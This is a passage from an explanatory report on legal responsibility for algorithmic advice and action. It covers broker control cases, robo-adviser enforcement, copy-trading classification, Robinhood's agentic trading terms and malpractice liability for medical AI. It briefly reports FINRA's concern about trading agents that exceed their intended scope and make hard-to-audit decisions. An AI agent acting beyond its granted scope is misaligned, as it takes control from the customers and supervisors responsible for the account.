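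Leib's case contrasts with *Hecht v. Harris*, which the court also discussed. Mrs Hecht was a 77-year-old widow who received a slip confirming each trade and spoke to her broker several times a week. The courts still found that the broker controlled her account, because she understood little about securities and nothing about the commodities he also traded.

In *Follansbee v. Davis Skaggs & Co Inc* (1982), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a broker's control of an account depends on whether the customer can evaluate the broker's recommendations and reject one that seems unsuitable. Merrill Follansbee, a Presbyterian minister with an economics degree, had lost much of his inheritance through short-term trading. The trial judge found that his broker controlled the account, but the appeals court reversed that finding because Follansbee was clearly able to make his own decisions.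 He analysed company reports, sometimes declined the broker's suggestions, and even misstated his tax bracket so that he could invest in a cattle-feeding venture against the broker's advice.

A customer doesn't lose control of an account just by usually following the broker's advice, since customers who distrust a broker's advice tend to find another broker. This rule seems sensible, because if agreement alone proved control, brokers would take on more duties the more their customers trusted their advice. With AI agents too, a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the user or the agent is in control.

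But people who can judge a recommendation don't always do so, as the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment showed. The doctrine protects people like Mrs Hecht, who couldn't evaluate the advice, but not capable people who stop trying. Courts have kept the protection narrow. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2002), the ruling in a case brought by de Kwiatkowski, a Bear Stearns customer, was that giving advice creates no duty to update it when circumstances change. The exception is for brokers who effectively take control of an account because the client is incapacitated or vulnerable.

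Since 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers, whether or not they control the account, to have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of trades they recommend to a retail customer is not excessive. Regulators could therefore challenge trading like that in Leib's account today without proving that the broker controlled it.

### One rebalance in three accounts

Suppose the $100,000 portfolio that has drifted to 68% shares holds a share fund and a bond fund, both traded on an exchange. Restoring the 60/40 split means moving $8,000 from the share fund to the bond fund.

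In the first account, the client approves each trade. The broker calls and recommends the move, the client agrees, and the broker places both orders. If shares climb back to 68% by the summer, the broker has no duty to notice unless the firm has agreed to monitor the account.

In the second account, the client approves the two funds and the $8,000 but leaves the timing to the broker, who waits for a good price. The broker sells the shares on Monday afternoon but hasn't bought the bonds when the market closes. The broker's authority to choose the timing has now expired, so the broker has to ask again on Tuesday, unless the client has extended it in writing.

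Suppose that, in the second plan, the client instead approves a rule under which the broker restores 60/40 whenever the split drifts by more than five percentage points. The client hasn't approved a definite amount, because nobody knows how much the broker will need to sell next time. The time and price exception therefore no longer applies, so the broker needs written authority, and the firm must supervise each order. The broker may also have become an adviser, depending on how the SEC views a narrow instruction with no end date.

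In the third account, the manager has full discretion under a mandate to keep between 55% and 65% in shares. At 68%, the manager has to sell at least $3,000 of shares to return to that range, but may sell the full $8,000 or choose different funds. The manager does not call the client first. But if the manager knows the client has just retired, the duty of care may require asking whether this mix is still appropriate.

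The table compares the US duties for three accounts. A broker handles the first two, and a firm that is both a broker and a registered adviser manages the third.

| | Client approves each trade | Client approves the plan, not the timing | Manager has full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client decides | Each trade | The funds and the amount | The mandate |
| Permission | Before each trade | Before the trade, normally for that day only | In writing at the start, with written acceptance by the firm |
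| Before the trade | Study the investment, explain its risks, disclose conflicts | The same | Understand the client's objectives, investigate investments, disclose conflicts |
| Placing the trade | Carry out the order promptly | Choose the time and price in the client's interest, and record the discretion | Seek best execution |
| After the trade | No continuing duty unless the firm agreed to monitor | The same | Report the trade, monitor the portfolio and respond to changes |
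| Supervision of discretion | Not needed | Exempt from Rule 3260 | Firm approves each order promptly and reviews the account frequently |

If a fee-charging adviser handled the first account instead of a broker, the client would still approve each trade, but the adviser would probably also have a duty to monitor the account. In the EU, the first two accounts would involve investment advice, so the firm would have to assess whether the recommendation was suitable. The third would involve portfolio management, which requires periodic reports and, for now, the 10% notice. After a full rebalance to 60/40, shares would have to fall by about 17% to trigger the notice if bond prices didn't change.

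### The contrast with device law

Financial law separates advisers from discretionary managers mainly by who decides on the trade. A stock recommendation with no explanation is still advice if the client decides whether to follow it. The US rule for medical decision support software depends instead on whether a professional can check the basis of the recommendation, so software that gives a doctor an unexplained recommendation counts as a medical device even though the doctor makes the decision.

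A good explanation can exempt medical software from device regulation, but an investment adviser owes a fiduciary duty no matter how well they explain their recommendations. One reason is probably the audience. The device exemption covers only advice to health professionals, while many investment clients are laypeople who hired an adviser because they couldn't evaluate investments themselves.

The de facto control cases use a test very close to independent review under device law. In a passage that the Ninth Circuit later quoted, a court asked whether the customer could "independently evaluate" the broker's suggestions, given the available information and the customer's ability to interpret it. But financial law uses this test to add duties when the customer can't evaluate the advice, whereas device law uses independent review to remove regulation when the user can.

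Medical and financial regulators also intervene at different times. The FDA often requires evidence about a product before it is sold, such as the trial of the eye test IDx-DR. A portfolio manager has to register and accept continuing duties but doesn't have to prove beforehand that the strategy works. Continuing duties suit a service that changes with the client and the market, but they do little to protect someone whose first loss is irreversible.

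The choice of test matters for UpDoc, the insulin app. Under the main financial test, the app only gives advice. But a patient who can't tell whether 22 units is a sensible dose is in much the same position as Mrs Hecht. Under the reasoning in her case, whoever chose the dosing rule would have a continuing duty to monitor the treatment, even though the patient approved every injection.

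## Robo-advisers, copy trading and AI trading agents

Well before AI agents could trade, financial regulators had to decide whether software was advising clients or managing their money. Robo-advisers were easy to classify because the firms behind them mostly registered as advisers and took discretion over their clients' accounts. Copy trading was more disputed. AI agents are even harder to classify because a customer can connect an agent from one company to a trading account at another, and it is unclear whether either company owes the customer an adviser's duties.

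### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser is an online service that invests clients' money by algorithm. The client fills in a questionnaire, often about age, income and goals, and the software generates a portfolio from the answers. It then usually buys the investments and rebalances them without asking about each trade, so it executes trades as well as advising. The SEC (2017) noted when announcing guidance for these services that robo-advisers are typically registered investment advisers and owe clients the usual fiduciary duty.

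The SEC staff's guidance, reproduced in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), offers suggestions, not binding rules. Most of it adapts an adviser's ordinary duties to a service in which the client may never speak to anyone. The staff suggest telling clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, what it assumes, and when a person would override it, such as by halting trading in a stressed market. They also suggest telling clients that the algorithm might rebalance more often than they expect.

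A questionnaire can miss contradictions that a human adviser would ask about. For example, a client might answer that she can't afford any losses and then choose the most aggressive portfolio. The staff suggest that the software alert clients to answers that seem inconsistent, or flag those answers for someone at the firm to follow up on.

The staff also want firms to consider written procedures for testing the code before and after release, and for overseeing any outside company that develops, owns or manages the algorithm. So a firm that buys its algorithm from another company is still responsible to its clients as their adviser.

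Two later SEC cases show what this responsibility can cost. In June 2022, three Charles Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash. According to the SEC, Schwab told clients it set the amount of cash through a disciplined method, although its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower their returns for the same amount of risk. Schwab's bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The settlement comprised a $135 million penalty and $52 million in repaid profits and interest.

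In April 2023, Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty over software that sold investments at a loss to reduce clients' tax bills. The SEC found that Betterment had not told clients about a change in how often the software scanned their accounts, a programming constraint that affected some of them, and two coding errors that stopped it from selling some investments when it should have. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or less than $160 each on average. Few clients would notice or sue over a loss that small, so a regulator may be the only party with a reason to act when an algorithm makes small mistakes in thousands of accounts.

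Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. The cases mostly concerned what the firms told their clients, so they don't establish that an adviser is liable whenever its algorithm invests badly. However, it was clear in both cases who the adviser was.

### Copy trading

Copy trading lets one investor automatically repeat another's trades. Suppose Ana puts $2,000 into copying a trader, Ben. When Ben spends 5% of his account on a share, the platform spends $100 of Ana's money on the same share. Ben chose the share without knowing of Ana, and the platform only copied his trade. EU investment law doesn't define copy trading, so supervisors have to decide which regulated service, if any, the platform is providing.

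Under ESMA's *Supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading services* (2023), a non-binding briefing, whether copy trading counts as portfolio management depends mainly on whether the client has to act before each trade. If a client clicks an "autocopy" button and doesn't have to intervene again, that click is effectively a mandate, and the platform is managing the client's portfolio. If the client has to confirm each trade, the platform isn't managing the portfolio, though it may be giving investment advice or handling orders.

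ESMA treats an arrangement as portfolio management if the client can intervene but doesn't have to. For example, Ana might have ten minutes to change or cancel each trade, but the trade goes through if she does nothing. ESMA compares approving trades in bulk beforehand to a blank cheque, and doesn't count it as intervening in each one either.

*Copy trading*, a guidance page from the UK regulator, the FCA, sets out the same position but adds an exception. A client who sets the precise conditions for each order, such as buying share A when its price on market B reaches level C, is making the investment decision, even though the order is executed automatically.

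| What the client does | Likely service |
|---|---|
| Sees a trade on social media and places the same order | Execution of orders |
| Confirms each trade that the platform suggests | Advice, order handling or both |
| Sets the exact conditions that trigger each order | Not portfolio management, according to the FCA |
| Has a time limit to cancel each trade | Portfolio management |
| Clicks "autocopy" and sets a maximum loss | Portfolio management |

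The FCA's view is that the platform exercises discretion by automatically executing someone else's signals. A platform could object that it only relays Ben's judgement, and the FCA's view does stretch the ordinary meaning of discretion, but there is a good practical reason for it. Ben picks trades without knowing whether they suit Ana, so if the platform were treated as only relaying his trades, nobody would have to check. ESMA gives that duty to the firm that manages the portfolio and carries out the trades. It also expects the firm to have controls that keep copied trades within the client's mandate.

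This is probably the closest regulators have come to ruling on advising versus executing. It has the same weakness as every approval test, since Ana could tap "confirm" on a hundred trades without reading them and the platform still wouldn't count as managing her money. But it settles several cases that a product designer might otherwise exploit. ESMA's *Autotrading* (2025) extended the same classification to copy trading in crypto-assets.

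### Coinbase Advisor and Robinhood's agents

Coinbase Advisor provides AI-generated guidance on shares, derivatives and crypto-assets to some paying subscribers of the crypto exchange Coinbase. *The AI Adviser Paradox* (Pratt, 2026) reports that the company behind it has registered with the SEC as an investment adviser and that users must confirm every trade. Coinbase also warns that the outputs may be inaccurate and shouldn't be users' only source of information. The warning may help users decide how much to trust the software, but it can't remove the company's fiduciary duty, which clients can't waive altogether.

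Robinhood, a US brokerage, launched Agentic Trading in May 2026. A customer opens a separate account and connects an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, which can place orders there. The agents could trade only shares at first, but options followed soon after, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Finder also lists similar products from other firms, including one for outside agents that Coinbase introduced in June.

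The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents call functions in other software. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one function that simulates an order and returns any warnings, and another that places the order. A customer placing an order by hand would normally read those warnings, but when an agent is used, it receives them first and the customer may never see them.

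When it launched the service, Robinhood (2026) promised AI products for everyday investors and people who consider themselves experts. By late September it was offering an agent inside its own app to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes how customers pick a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and instruct it in plain English. The instruction can be as simple as buying $200 of Ford stock. "Loops", a feature Robinhood has announced, could also let customers tell the agent to look for opportunities while they sleep.

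Roberts also reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for outside agents and that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions a day per account, so the figure presumably includes data requests as well as trades.

Under Robinhood's agreement for its Cortex Assistant, the software can fill in an order, but the customer must always review the price, quantity and fees and then tap a confirmation button. Robinhood's trading agents can work in much the same way. *Put institutional power to work*, a Robinhood product page, describes trade approvals as on by default. A customer can turn them off with one setting, which moves the agent from advising to executing.

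Coinbase Advisor, which can't trade without the user's confirmation, comes with a registered adviser, while a Robinhood agent that trades alone doesn't. If duties increased with autonomy, one would expect the reverse. The difference arises because Coinbase presents its product as advice, whereas Robinhood, according to Roberts, maintains that hosting agents isn't financial advice and that using one is like asking the internet or a friend.

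That comparison is reasonable for an agent that only makes suggestions, but it fails once the agent can trade without approval, because a friend who suggests a share doesn't also buy it with your money. ESMA's briefing similarly distinguishes a client who sees a trade on social media and places the order herself from one whose platform copies it automatically.

### What Robinhood's terms do

Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into an agentic account, turns off approvals, and tells an outside agent to build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry. Robinhood gives a similar request as an example of what agents can do. The agent relies on an outdated report and buys shares in a company that has since lost its main customer, and the account loses $1,500.

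Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* treats that purchase as the customer's own decision, saying that "all investment decisions are yours" even when an agent places the orders. The customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades. Robinhood does not guarantee that the agent's output is accurate or suitable, and its product page says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. A robo-adviser that followed the SEC staff's guidance, by contrast, would oversee an algorithm supplied by another company.

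The terms also make the customer responsible for monitoring positions and ensuring that the agent works as intended. Yet they warn that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. A customer who turned approvals off to avoid watching the account has therefore still agreed to monitor it, and may not be able to do so effectively.

The separate account is a safeguard because the agent can trade only there. This customer could lose the $5,000 but not savings in other accounts, provided the agent doesn't borrow or use options that can lose more than they cost. The agent can read much more, including the balances, positions and order history of every Robinhood account the customer has. An adviser would use much of this information to judge whether an investment was suitable, though under these terms nobody has a duty to do so.

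Robinhood wrote its *AI Agent Agreement* for employees testing its in-app agent before release, and the terms for customers may differ. The agreement states that the agent is not an investment adviser and that the user directs the strategy. Testers who turn approvals off accept that they may not see quotes or disclosures they would normally see when placing a trade, even if the law requires Robinhood to display them. They can set up automated tasks that run as often as every minute. Switching a task off prevents new orders but doesn't cancel any that Robinhood has already received.

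These terms allocate losses between Robinhood and the customer, to the extent that courts enforce them. They can't determine who counts as an investment adviser, which is a matter of securities law.

### Who the adviser might be

Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, ask whether an agent that recommends or places trades for a retail customer is giving investment advice under the Advisers Act. If it is, they also ask whether the adviser is the agent's developer, the platform, or the firm that licenses the tool to customers. They think the SEC may answer these questions case by case through enforcement, and that litigation over the outcomes could last for years.

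The user can hardly be the adviser, because the Act covers people who advise others for pay. If the agent is the user's tool, there may be no adviser.

The developer of a general-purpose model runs a business and charges for its product, but it may not know that a particular customer has connected the model to a brokerage account. It could also cite *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court held that a publisher of impersonal investment newsletters was not an adviser under the Investment Advisers Act. The *Lowe* defence looks weak once the model reads a customer's holdings and chooses trades for them.

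The platform can see every order and is already a regulated broker. If the law attributed the agent's choices to Robinhood, Robinhood might become an adviser, as a broker with unlimited discretion does. FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts would also be hard to apply, because it requires customers to authorise a named individual. Robinhood can argue that it isn't exercising discretion. That is plausible for an outside agent but less so for the in-app agent, because Robinhood chooses which models are available and, according to the employee terms, supplies the tools, skills and interface.

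ESMA's briefing covers a similar split between firms. If one firm collects trading signals and automatically turns them into orders, and a second firm only executes those orders, ESMA treats the first as the portfolio manager. By analogy, the provider of an outside agent would be the manager and Robinhood only the broker. But if a single firm runs the whole service and has a direct link to the traders whose signals it uses, ESMA considers it highly unlikely that the firm is only executing orders. An in-app agent resembles this arrangement. The analogy has no legal force in the US, and it is a little unfair to the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, who did not set out to sell trading signals.

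### Is the agent the customer's own tool?

There is a better argument for Robinhood's view than the one about asking a friend. Brokers have long accepted stop orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a level the customer chose. Customers can also write their own trading programs, and a broker doesn't become their adviser by accepting the orders. Someone who uses an agent likewise chooses the model, writes the instructions, decides how much money to risk, and can disconnect the agent. If brokers owed a fiduciary duty whenever they accepted orders from agents, many would probably stop accepting them, and only people who could program would be able to automate their trading.

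This argument works well for some instructions and badly for others. Another of Robinhood's examples is to buy $100 of a particular stock whenever it falls by 2% or more in a day. The customer has chosen the stock, the amount and the trigger, so the instruction fits the FCA's exception, and the agent does little more than a stop order. (Unlike a stop order, though, a language model could misread the instruction.) With the portfolio of little-known AI suppliers, the customer has chosen only a theme, and the agent decides which companies to buy, how much of each, and when.

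The second instruction seems no different from a mandate. Although Ana also chose whom to copy, how much to invest and when to stop, she did not make the trading decisions, and ESMA treated the platform as her portfolio manager.

The case for treating agents as tools is strongest when customers can evaluate the trades themselves, but Robinhood now offers agents to everyone on its platform. Some of those customers will resemble Mrs Hecht, the widow whose broker had de facto control of her account because she couldn't judge his trades. Pratt quotes Jordan Baldwin, who heads Robinhood's business for investment advisers, as saying that advisers currently aren't allowed to hire an AI agent to manage customers' money. Robo-advisers show that advisers can delegate trading to some software, so Baldwin presumably meant agents built on language models. If so, an inexperienced customer is allowed to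 hand an account to an agent that a professional adviser isn't allowed to use on the customer's behalf.

Another objection concerns conflicts of interest. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US Congress, warn that a model's training data may lead it to favour certain companies, products or trading strategies. A human adviser has to disclose or eliminate conflicts. Under the tool theory, nobody has an adviser's duty to look for such a bias in a model, and customers have no practical way to find it themselves.

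The tool argument seems right for an agent that carries out exact instructions, but wrong for an in-app agent that pursues an open-ended goal without approval. An outside agent with an open-ended goal is the hardest case, because the customer needs an adviser's protection just as much, but the company best placed to provide it may be a developer that securities regulators have never supervised.

### What regulators said in 2026

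In a 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, the SEC's chairman rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", while stressing that these were his personal views and not the SEC's. This principle seems to cover Robinhood's in-app agent. For an outside agent, the dispute would mostly be about who deployed it, because Robinhood could argue that the customer did.

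On June 23, Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats sent Atkins a letter with 13 questions and asked for answers by the end of July. They wanted to know when an agent or its developer would have to register, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties. They also asked whether the SEC had given any platform formal approval, relief or guidance before launch. They urged the SEC to return to the issues in its unadopted 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software.

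FINRA's 2026 oversight report identified autonomous agents as needing new kinds of supervision, according to Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks*. According to Pratt, the report's concerns include agents that exceed their intended scope and decisions that are hard to audit. A demand for more supervision would be hard to reconcile with broker terms stating that the broker does not supervise the agents.

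The UK's Mills Review treated an agent's permissions and freedom of choice as central to how regulators should view it, but it was a report to the FCA, not a set of rules. The FCA's reasoning on copy trading may already go further, because under it a UK platform that ran an agent with an open-ended goal and no approval step would probably need permission to manage investments.

ESMA published a briefing on algorithmic trading on February 26, 2026. It gives guidance to investment firms, banks and national supervisors (Manta and Marinai, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*). Among other subjects, it covers how AI interacts with algorithmic trading, how firms should test and outsource their systems, and pre-trade controls, which check orders automatically before they reach the market (A&O Shearman, *ESMA Publishes Supervisory Briefing On Algorithmic Trading In The EU*).

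Foster and Sherman worry that agents trained on similar data will make similar trades and increase volatility. Controls at the broker could also address this danger, which customers' approval can't. Suppose 100,000 agents read the same false rumour and each proposes selling $500 of the same share. Every customer might approve what looks like a small, sensible sale, but together they would be selling $50 million. Each customer sees only their own order, but a broker that receives all the orders can slow them down.

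## Liability when a professional reviews the AI's output

Robinhood's customers agree in advance to bear the losses from an agent's trades, but patients rarely have any agreement with the company that makes their doctor's software. If a doctor follows bad AI advice and the patient is harmed, the patient may sue the doctor, the hospital, the developer or all three. The claim against the doctor usually relies on the most settled law.

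Courts have decided few cases in which a professional reviewed an AI's output. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. They found that courts don't seem to distinguish AI from older software, so cases about ordinary hospital software are a reasonable guide for now.

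### How a malpractice claim works

Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 100 mg, but its label says to give 50 mg to patients with poor kidney function, whose bodies clear the drug slowly. Software recommends 100 mg for one of these patients, the doctor accepts the recommendation, and the overdose permanently damages the patient's hearing. As Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, the patient has to prove duty, breach and causation, and these elements of negligence are much the same in the US and Germany.

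A doctor who treats a patient owes that patient reasonable care, so the duty is rarely in dispute. The parties mostly argue about the standard of care, which determines what counts as a breach. Courts used to rely heavily on what doctors customarily do, but they have moved towards asking what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances. In the US, each side hires medical experts, and a jury usually decides between them. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

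The doctor in this example probably breached the duty if the kidney result was on the screen and any competent doctor would have known to halve the dose. The software's suggestion of 100 mg is no defence. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts consider professionals responsible for their final decisions, including how they use the software's advice.

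The claim can still fail for lack of causation. Suppose the laboratory had mixed up two samples, so the patient's record showed healthy kidneys. The doctor was careless to accept the dose without checking anything, but a careful doctor would have read the record and given 100 mg too. A doctor who accepts AI advice without checking it is therefore liable only for errors that a proper check would probably have caught.

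### When following or rejecting the advice is a breach

A claim normally arises only when a doctor follows wrong advice from an AI or rejects correct advice.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Patient gets the right dose, so there is no claim | Patient gets the wrong dose. Breach if a competent doctor would have accepted the advice |
| AI is wrong | Patient gets the wrong dose. Breach if a competent doctor would have noticed the error | Patient gets the right dose, so there is no claim |

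The standard for either claim is what a competent doctor would have done with the information available at the time, so whether the AI was right doesn't settle it. A doctor may reject correct advice for a good reason, such as a newer blood test that the software hadn't used. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning about the patient's kidneys without reading it has probably breached the duty.

Following advice that departs from ordinary practice is riskier for the doctor. If the software recommends 30 mg because of a pattern no guideline mentions, and the treatment fails, experts may testify that no other doctor would have given so little. Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* concluded that the "safest" way to use medical AI is to confirm existing decisions. Using it only that way would waste much of the value of any AI that is better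 than its users. It may also become unsafe legally, since doctors could one day be negligent for ignoring a tool that has become accurate and common.

Blame for a wrong AI output may fall on the clinic that used the software. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to an Alabama clinic for a heart check in 2015 after his father died with a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran tests designed by HeartWise, a company whose software marked his heart ultrasound as normal. He died less than three weeks after getting the results, and a private autopsy found a different congenital heart condition. His widow's cardiology expert blamed the clinic, not the software, for using a program meant for people in their fifties on a 29-year-old.

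In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, the Alabama Supreme Court revived the negligence claims against the doctors on procedural grounds, because the lower court had dismissed claims that the doctors' motion never addressed. The decision therefore doesn't establish how far doctors may rely on software, although Mello and Guha describe the case as going to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's output or reached the right decision themselves.

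### The learned intermediary doctrine

Manufacturers generally have to warn people about the dangers of their products. For prescription drugs and devices, US courts apply the *learned intermediary doctrine*, under which a manufacturer meets this duty by giving adequate warnings to the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor knows the patient and can explain which risks matter. Reed Smith, a law firm that openly favours the doctrine, quotes a 2022 ruling in which a Washington court said that every US state has adopted it in some form.

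How the doctrine applies to AI software is much less settled. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* suggests that it may still protect a developer whose software assists the doctor, for example by flagging drug interactions. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* warns that companies could lose this defence when their AI makes some decisions in place of doctors, such as by identifying normal scans that no doctor then reads. Updates also make the doctrine harder to apply, because a warning that was accurate for one version may be wrong for the next. Holland & Knight's *Digital Health Liability Law in Flux* (2026) reports that predictions about litigation risk from early 2023 already included the question of how the doctrine may apply to software that changes over time.

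The doctrine assumes that the doctor can evaluate the risks better than the patient can. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* objects that the developer of a language model is better placed than the doctor to detect a fluent answer with invented evidence. The doctor is still useful as an intermediary, because the developer knows nothing about the individual patient. But the objection does mean that the developer should have to give specific warnings, such as "the software ignores kidney results older than 30 days," so that the doctor knows what to check. A doctor warned only that "outputs may be inaccurate" has little idea which outputs to distrust. If courts accepted that general warning as adequate, developers could shift the risk of nearly every error to doctors with one sentence.

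Even a good warning answers only a claim about warnings. The patient can still argue that the developer designed the software badly.

### Reaching the developer

The most useful case on design is *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), from the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In April 2016, the surgeon Alexandria Booth removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea. She wanted staff to monitor his blood oxygen continuously from that afternoon, and entered the order in Cerner's hospital software.

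Booth chose "daily" and "once" from the software's menus. She didn't know that "once" set the start time to 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had chosen to fit its pharmacy's schedule. The entry screen still showed 4:34 that afternoon. The real start time appeared only on a list of all 30 orders for Taylor. The monitoring order came last, and a doctor had to scroll across several screens to see its details. Booth approved all the orders together. Taylor went without continuous monitoring overnight, and at about 10:30 the next morning she found him unresponsive. He had suffered brain damage.

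The trial court ruled for Cerner without a trial, but the appeals court reversed, two to one. The majority held that a jury could find two design defects: the misleading start time, and a list that let doctors approve orders without seeing their details. A jury could also find that Cerner should have warned users, because a doctor elsewhere had complained in 2009 about a dose that the software delayed until the next day. Cerner had responded by making the start time brighter on that hospital's screens.

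Booth's own mistake didn't automatically release Cerner from liability. Under Virginia law, an injury can have several legal causes, and each negligent party is liable. Cerner could avoid liability only by proving that someone else's negligence was the sole cause. The opinion isn't binding precedent, and the court decided only that the claims deserved a trial. But the court treated an approval button that makes careless approval easy as a possible product defect, which matters for every developer whose agent asks for permission in batches.

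HeartWise did better on negligence. The Alabama court pointed out that Sampson's widow had never alleged a negligent design, and that interpreting the results was the clinic's job. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* attributes this outcome to the licence, which left final responsibility for diagnosis with the clinic. But the court let a fraud claim against HeartWise proceed. The company told the court that its program only screened patients, while its brochure promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". A developer that wants doctors to take responsibility for diagnosis should probably not advertise its software as making the diagnosis.

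In New Jersey, a widower sued a doctor and a software company after his wife died while taking an unusual combination of weight-loss drugs that the company's software had reportedly endorsed. The trial court rejected the widower's expert, but an appeals court revived the claims, according to *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018).

Patients face several other obstacles in suing developers:

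- **Software may not count as a product.** Strict product liability requires a product, and courts have hesitated to apply it to software that only gives information or advice. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, argue that FDA regulation suggests the software is a medical product. By that reasoning, decision support that is exempt from device law might be harder to sue over. The EU's new product liability rules cover software.
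- **The patient has to identify the defect.** Mello and Guha found that it isn't enough to show that software made an error; plaintiffs need to show how and why. Taylor's grandmother, who brought the case against Cerner, could point to a wrong time on a screen. A patient whose doctor followed a language model may have nothing so concrete.
- **Federal law blocks some claims.** Patients can't bring certain state-law injury claims over some devices that FDA has reviewed. Exempt software presumably can't use this defence, because it isn't a device.

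Hospitals and developers can also divide the cost by contract. Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. They think hospitals have the bargaining power to get such terms because many developers compete for their business.

### What mock jurors decide

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked a representative sample of US adults to judge a doctor who treated a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard one of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

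Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new samples in the US and Germany, including German doctors, who more closely resemble the experts that German courts appoint. The table shows the average ratings. A higher rating means the decision was judged more reasonable, and so carries less risk of liability.

| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults, 2023 (1,358) | German doctors, 2023–24 (248) |
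|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to doctors who rejected standard advice. More surprisingly, doctors who rejected nonstandard advice, and so gave the normal dose, got no clear benefit. This is evidence against the view that doctors are safest if they use AI only to confirm ordinary practice. The rating penalty for rejecting standard advice seems to have fallen in the US, from 1.9 points to 0.7, though both numbers come from a single story about one drug.

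*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a 2025 study in which Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 laypeople for verdicts in two malpractice cases against radiologists, one about a missed brain bleed and one about a missed abnormality in the chest. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

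Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did so among those who had learned how often the AI is wrong when it clears a scan. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study the same group published in March 2026, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it once before seeing the AI's result. The extra reading didn't help this patient, so the mock jurors were giving credit for visible effort. A hospital might adopt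 double reading for the legal protection even if it doesn't catch more bleeds.

Real jurors hear competing experts and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury decides them. But lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury would do, so these attitudes can affect many cases that never reach trial.

### Who absorbs the blame

Critics argue that reviewers take the blame for failures they could not have prevented, and that this protects the companies that built and deployed the system. They call such a reviewer a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside, or a *liability sponge*.

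*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* makes a similar criticism. It calls the idea that AI systems only ever advise a "legal fiction", because clinicians are very unlikely to catch most of an AI's errors in daily practice, especially if their employer has told them that the AI performs better than they do. The experiments on human review mostly support this, although some reviewers did much better than others.

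In principle, negligence law already protects a reviewer who had no real chance of catching the AI's error, because missing it isn't a breach if experienced doctors would have missed it too. According to the article, the patient will then find negligence very hard to prove. So on paper, the patient bears the loss without compensation more often than the critics' metaphors suggest.

Jurors may be harsher than the doctrine requires. In the radiology study, many more participants sided against a radiologist who missed a bleed when the AI had flagged it. Some of that blame is fair, because a flag gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates, so some of it probably came from overestimating the AI's accuracy.

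The reviewer also often isn't the one who pays. Taylor's grandmother brought her malpractice claim against the hospital and Booth's employer, who settled. It is better for them to pay than Booth, since an employer can change workloads and a hospital can demand better software. But this doesn't protect a doctor's reputation or peace of mind.

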